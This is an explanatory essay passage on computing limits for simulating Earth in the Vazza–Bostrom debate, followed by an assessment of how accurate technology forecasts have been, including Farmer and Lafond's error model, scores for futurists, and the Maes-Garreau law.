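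The low-resolution Earth needs only what the Sun gives off in two minutes, but running it would be extremely slow. Vazza sets the resolution at about 10⁻²³ metres, the wavelength of the most energetic neutrinos that detectors on Earth have recorded. Neutrinos are particles that pass through the whole planet, so he argues that its interior needs the same resolution. Each step can then last no longer than light takes to cross that distance, which makes more than 10³¹ steps for every simulated second. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest kind that physics is thought to allow, would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years for one second of simulated time. (Vazza prints 14 million years for the lower figure, but his 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds are 1.3 million years.)

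He also tries a longer time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. Simulating one second then takes between 40 seconds and about three hours, but requires at least 10³⁷ watts, tens of billions of times the Sun's output.

### Simulating only what people notice

Vazza and Bostrom disagree mainly about what a simulation has to include. Simulating one second of Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations, more than 10⁴⁵ times as many as Bostrom's highest estimate for the whole of human history. Vazza's calculation does not rule out a computer that performs 10⁴² operations per second.

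Bostrom had already written in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was "obviously infeasible". He proposed that simulators would leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in small details only when someone looked. In the FAQ he names Vazza and says that critics who assume a complete simulation "miss the point". Video games already create scenery as players reach it. Simulators could also read simulated brains to see where people were about to look, and edit a memory or rerun a few seconds if someone noticed a mistake. For the neutrinos, they would need to produce convincing detector readings, without tracking particles through the whole planet.

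Edge and Brown (2026) replied similarly in a commentary in the journal that had published Vazza's paper. An essay about that commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, says that Vazza calculates what it would take to simulate physics, when the argument only requires simulating experience. Vazza (2026) stood by his result and joked that the two sides could keep telling each other forever that they had missed the point.

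Vazza's paper does consider simulating only brains. He answers that many people need a consistent world to share, and that once they start doing experiments, this quickly grows into a detailed model of the planet. The essay fairly objects that he asserts this without showing it. But Bostrom doesn't calculate how much computing power a consistent world would need either. He estimates the power needed for brains and says only that the environment would need additional power. If the environment needed a thousand times as much computation as the brains, his planet-sized computer would still finish simulating human history in about 0.015 seconds, using his highest estimate for the brains.

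Computers inside the simulation are the hardest part to fake, because people can check their results. Bostrom accepts that simulators may have to reproduce them down to individual logic elements, and that this might eventually take more computing power than simulating the brains. Gwern adds that people could deliberately use up the simulators' resources by running every possible program, since there is no general shortcut for predicting what a program will do.

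A rough comparison suggests that simulating the world's computers could already take a significant amount of computing. Simulating eight billion brains at 10¹⁴ operations per second each would take 8 × 10²³ operations per second, and the world's dedicated AI chips performed about 4 × 10²² in March 2026. If simulators needed a thousand operations to reproduce each of the chips' operations, the chips would take 50 times as much computing as the brains. If each brain needed 10¹⁷ operations per second, the chips would take only a twentieth as much. Either total is tiny beside 10⁴², but computing power is growing much faster than the population.

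### Simulators with different physics

Bostrom also replies to Vazza that the simulators' universe may allow far more powerful computers than this one does. Vazza partly agrees. He generated a million imaginary universes in which constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity varied at random, and found some where simulating a low-resolution Earth would be feasible. Their constants differed from the real ones by orders of magnitude, and he doesn't claim that life could exist there. He says nobody could test the idea if the simulators' universe had entirely different physical laws.

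This reply defends the idea that people today live in a simulation, but it doesn't support the argument that they probably do. Ancestor-simulations copy the simulators' own past, so the simulators' physics should closely resemble the physics they simulate. And the only evidence that Nᵢ is large comes from applying known physics to designs like Drexler's and Bradbury's.

If people today do live in a simulation, the evidence about physics may describe a made-up world. Bostrom answers that either they live in a simulation, in which case the third alternative is true, or they don't, in which case the evidence is genuine and the argument holds. This answer works only if known physics allows vast computing power, so unknown physics outside the simulation can't make up for a mistake in Drexler's or Bradbury's numbers.

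### Simulations inside simulations

Harris supports the second alternative by considering how much computing power simulations would need. If simulated people build simulations of their own, the computer at the bottom has to run all of them. Eventually it would run out of power, or its owners would shut down a simulation that was using too much. A posthuman civilisation that can't tell whether it is simulated would therefore risk its own existence by starting a simulation. Harris concludes that such civilisations would probably decide not to.

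Cheaper computing wouldn't remove the danger, because a simulated civilisation can measure only the resources inside its own world. But Bostrom suggests that instead of shutting everything down, simulators could stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, or end a civilisation without ending the individuals in it.

Harris's argument also works only if almost every posthuman civilisation accepts it. If one in a billion ignored the danger and ran a trillion simulations, there would still be a thousand simulated histories for every posthuman civilisation. The fear may also undermine itself, because if nearly all civilisations refrained, there would be few simulations, and each civilisation would have less reason to think it was in one and so less reason to refrain.

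## How accurate such forecasts have been, and how error grows with distance

The simulation argument does not depend on dates, but anyone can check a forecast that gives one. The table lists the main forecasts covered so far and how each stood in December 2026.

| Forecaster and year | Quantity | Ground | Predicted date | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 65,000 components on a chip | Trend | 1975 | About right |
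| Moore, 1975 | Doubling time of components slows to two years | Trend, adjusted for its causes | About 1980 | About right |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million | Trend | Before 2010 | Came true in 2004 |
| Drexler, 1992 | 10²¹ instructions per second in a sugar cube | Feasibility | None | Nobody has built it |
| Merkle, 1997 | Products made molecule by molecule | Feasibility and judgement | "A few decades" | Not yet, and too vague to fail |
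| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁴ operations per second | Trend | 2004–2008 | Came true in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁷ operations per second | Trend | 2015–2024 | Came true in 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 | Trend | 2020s | Came true in 2025, or 280 times short, depending on the count |
| Bradbury, 1999 | Enough processors for a Matrioshka brain | Feasibility, with a trend for the date | 2250 | Not due |
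| Lloyd, 2000 | At most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second from one kilogram | Physical limit | None | No machine comes near it |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 | Accelerating trend | About 2023 | At best a twentieth of the way |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, about 2004 | Molecular fabricator | Judgement | Within a decade | Missed |
| Stross, 2005 | Factories add 10²³ operations per second each day (corrected figure) | Fiction, drawing on a trend | 2010s | Far too early |
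| Cotra, 2020 | Training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Trend and assumed budget | 2025 | About right |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Trend, checked against physical limits | 2030 | Not due; power and chips on course |
| RAND, 2025 | 68 gigawatts for AI data centers | Trend | 2027 | Not due; may come slightly late |
| Musk, 2026 | Orbit is the cheapest place for AI computing | Judgement about launch prices | Early 2029 | Not due |

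Not counting the novel, seven of the trend forecasts have passed their target dates, and only Kurzweil's clearly missed. This sample makes such forecasts look more accurate than they are, because people remember Moore's article partly for having been right.

The six successful forecasts covered 26 years at most, and unlike Kurzweil's, none assumed that chips would improve at an ever faster rate. Several also allowed a margin for error in their dates. Bostrom gave a nine-year range for 10¹⁷, and Moravec's "before 2010" came true six years early. Those who forecast molecular fabricators had no trend to extend, because nobody had built a fabricator.

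In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) help to explain this pattern by distinguishing progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs "insight", an idea nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at estimating how long grind will take. Moore's law is the extreme case, because the efforts of a great many engineers average out to a steady rate. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem, and note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

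Armstrong and Sotala also point out that experts judge best when they soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast chip speeds find out within a few years, but nobody forecasting a Dyson swarm will live to see the result.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how large an error to expect, which a list of hits and misses doesn't show. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, they used old price records to make thousands of forecasts as if they didn't know the future, then compared them with what happened.

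They worked with the logarithm of a technology's cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. If y is that logarithm, then:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock that differs each year. The shocks average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of K. In this model, called a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. Someone who fits a straight line to past prices instead assumes that the price will return to the line after a bad year.

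To forecast t years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and continued it at the average rate of the past m years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks will arrive. Over t years they add up to a variance (the square of the typical error) of K²t.
- The forecaster has estimated the drift from only m years, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Applying it for t years multiplies the error by t and its variance by t², which gives K²t²/m.

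The total variance of the forecast error is K²(t + t²/m), where t is how far ahead the forecast reaches, m is how far back the record goes, and K is a constant. When t is less than m, the first term is larger, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of t. Beyond that point the second term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to t.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of prices. The errors grew with distance as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. The reason seems to be that shocks are correlated over time, so one bad year tends to follow another. When they allowed for this with one extra number, θ = 0.63, the formula matched the errors well.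 More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had less data at that distance.

The test is easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known to leave it out. For several decades, American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three.

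Only one of the 53 records, the price of American milk, is long enough to test a forecast more than 34 years ahead. So there is almost no evidence about how well the method works over fifty years, and none about a century.

### A ten-year and a thirty-year forecast

Farmer and Lafond's record for transistors covers 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The logarithm of the cost fell by 0.50 a year, so a dollar bought about 65% more transistors each year, and K was 0.24. A ten-year forecast from these figures goes as follows:

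- The central estimate is that a dollar will buy e^(0.50 × 10), or about 150 times, as many transistors.
- The simple error term is 10 + 10²/37 = 12.7.
- Allowing for runs of shocks changes this to [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²), which is 22.9.
- The typical error in the logarithm is 0.24 × √22.9 = 1.15.
- About 95% of outcomes should fall within twice that, or 2.3, of the central estimate. Since e^2.3 is 10, the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

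The table adds the thirty-year forecast and the same calculations for AI chips. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift uses only the first and last prices in a record, so the drift for AI chips can be calculated from the 37-fold gain in computing per dollar between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025. K has not been measured for AI chips, so the table uses the value for transistors.

| What a dollar buys | Years ahead | Central estimate | Possible error either way | 95% range |
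|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 10 | 150 times as many | 10 times | 15 to 1,500 |
| Transistors | 30 | 3.3 million times | 125 times | 26,000 to 410 million |
| AI computing | 10 | 54 times as much | 19 times | 3 to 1,000 |
| AI computing | 30 | 160,000 times | 1,500 times | 100 to 240 million |

The forecasts for AI chips are much less certain because the record is so short. Thirty years ahead, most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate of progress, and only more years of data can reduce that error.

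The possible error in transistor forecasts keeps growing with distance, with no sudden change at fifteen years, the point beyond which Bostrom distrusted Moore's law. At fifteen years, a forecast could be too high or too low by a factor of 20.

Even these ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond assumed that shocks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large ones are extremely rare. In their record for DRAM, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.45 a year, with a K of 0.38. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the price rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, which raised the logarithm by 1.5. That is five times K away from the expected fall, and under a bell curve such a shock would happen less than once in a million years. Comparing single quarters exaggerates the jump somewhat, since many of Farmer and Lafond's records use yearly averages.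 But the shortage suggests that extreme years are more common than a bell curve implies.

A different rule for extending the trend would not make forecasts much more accurate. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Google uses this rule to forecast the price of launching satellites. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts that assume cost falls at a steady yearly rate, as in Moore's law. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

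### From powers of ten to years

An error of 125 times in a forecast quantity is less serious when converted into an error in the date. If a quantity doubles every T years, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of F is wrong by about T × log₂F years. A factor of 125 is seven doublings, and transistors per dollar doubled every 1.4 years, so the thirty-year forecast could miss its date by about ten years in either direction. For AI chips, the thirty-year error is about 18 years. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, which is five years if each doubling takes six months and twenty years if each takes two years.

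Kurzweil's miss also looks smaller when measured in years. By the most generous count, $1,000 in late 2026 buys a twentieth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second he expected around 2023. Closing that gap would take 4.3 doublings, or seven and a half years at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, so his forecast would come true in 2034, about 11 years late. Counting the average dollar spent on AI chips, it would be about 14 years late. Such a delay would probably matter less to a person planning a career than to a company that had built its budget on the forecast.

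An error in the assumed doubling time shifts the forecast date much more over long distances. Going from 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the speed of the best ranked supercomputers, to the 10⁴² of Bradbury's planet-mass computer takes about 80 doublings. That would take 40 years if each doubling took six months, and 160 if each took two years. Even a carefully measured growth rate leaves a wide range of dates. Epoch AI puts the yearly growth in computing per dollar between 36% and 66%, and 80 doublings would take about 180 years at the lower rate and 110 at the higher.

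At that distance, the date depends much less on the machine's exact computing power than on the assumed doubling time. If Bradbury's figure were a hundred times too high, the date would be 6.6 doublings earlier, or 13 years at two years per doubling. Assuming a doubling time of two years instead of six months makes the date 120 years later.

### Scoring the futurists

Several people have scored much broader sets of predictions, most of them about technology in general. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked a panel of eight experts to rate them, and by the panel's average ratings, about 45% were accurate.

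Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, compared the accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts with their confidence in them. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, at odds between one in five and five to one, or a probability of 17% to 83%. They must therefore have thought the 100 innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely, which means they were badly overconfident.

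Three of the four best-rated predictions were about computers or communications, such as "Pervasive business use of computers". The four worst included two kinds of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. These eight predictions, out of 100, are some evidence that computing is easier to forecast, but they are too few to prove it.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so he wasn't selecting people for having been right. Arb scored only predictions from their nonfiction. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, as percentages that exclude ambiguous cases.

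| | All predictions | Technical predictions only | Difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected life-size, three-dimensional television that would show ballet in a slowly turning cube.

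The scores are a poor measure of timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually assigned these the average distance of the same writer's dated predictions. The marking is also subjective. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had language models find and mark the predictions in one Asimov article. The models and Arb's human scorers both identified ten of the same predictions, and gave the same mark to seven of them.

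Karnofsky judged the record "fine". He argues that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting long-range predictions right, and that their real failing is overconfidence. In his view, forecasts of transformative AI would deserve to be taken seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's.

The engineer Dan Luu, who also criticised Kurzweil's curve-fitting, came to nearly the opposite view. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The others' predictions were mostly too vague, too few or too far in the future for a firm score. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post, he also thinks this record counts against current attempts to predict the distant future. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*,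 a reply to his criticism of Karnofsky, suggests that part of the disagreement is about how to judge a track record.

The choice of forecasters probably explains some of the gap. A professional futurist has more reason to be bold than a novelist writing an occasional essay. Bold predictions fail more often, so a hit rate measures caution as well as skill. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's count, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. A fair test would compare each prediction with what well-informed people expected at the time, but Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled such people when Kahn and Wiener made their forecasts.

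Luu attributes the failures to predictors who applied one big idea, such as Moore's law, to every subject and seldom studied their own mistakes. In 1970, for example, the writer Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate from the rise in travel speed, which had gone from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. Kaku, writing in 1997, expected that chipmaking with ultraviolet light would reach its limit, that optical, molecular or DNA computers would have to take over, and that microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020.

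The better predictors in Luu's study knew their field in depth and learned from their errors. Luu picked them from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison, but Moore's 1975 forecast of a slowdown is a good example of this approach.

*Futurism's Track Record*, another forum post, suggests that futurists judge fairly well what will be technically feasible but often expect it too soon. This is the author's impression from reading many old predictions, not the result of a survey. Kurzweil's record fits the pattern, but the supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived six years before his deadline.

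### The Maes-Garreau law

Forecasters might also choose dates that suit them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She plotted the dates they predicted for this against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched. Maes didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, described the talk in *The Maes-Garreau Point* and proposed a law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's lifetime.

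Kelly's evidence was weaker than Maes's. He collected predictions of the Singularity and found that only half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming that everyone lived to 100. This doesn't show that the predicted dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's life.

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of predictions to test whether forecasters tend to expect human-level AI around the time of their own death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those, or 22%, gave a date within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 18% would have fallen in that range by chance.

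If people tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive in the last years of their own lives, older forecasters would expect a much shorter wait than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no relationship between age and expected wait, with a correlation of −0.017, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. It suggests that this pattern may still hold for predictions about copying minds into computers, which would save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

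Armstrong and Sotala did find that about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to seem important but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the database, shows that people gave similar waiting times before and after 2000, so the expected date moved later as the years passed.

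Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, but the result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used recorded how someone reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still repeated the original finding in 2025.

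With the groups sorted correctly, 54% of researchers working on general AI predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists and 27% of other AI researchers. People who choose to work on general AI seem to be more optimistic about it, but the data are sparse.

All of these dates are for AI. Forecasts of computing power leave less room for wishful thinking because they start from measured prices. Moravec and Kurzweil were both born in 1948. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain when he was in his seventies or about eighty, which fits the law, and Kurzweil expects the Singularity when he is 97. But in 1974, when he was 25, Moravec forecast only about ten years ahead, long before the likely end of his life.
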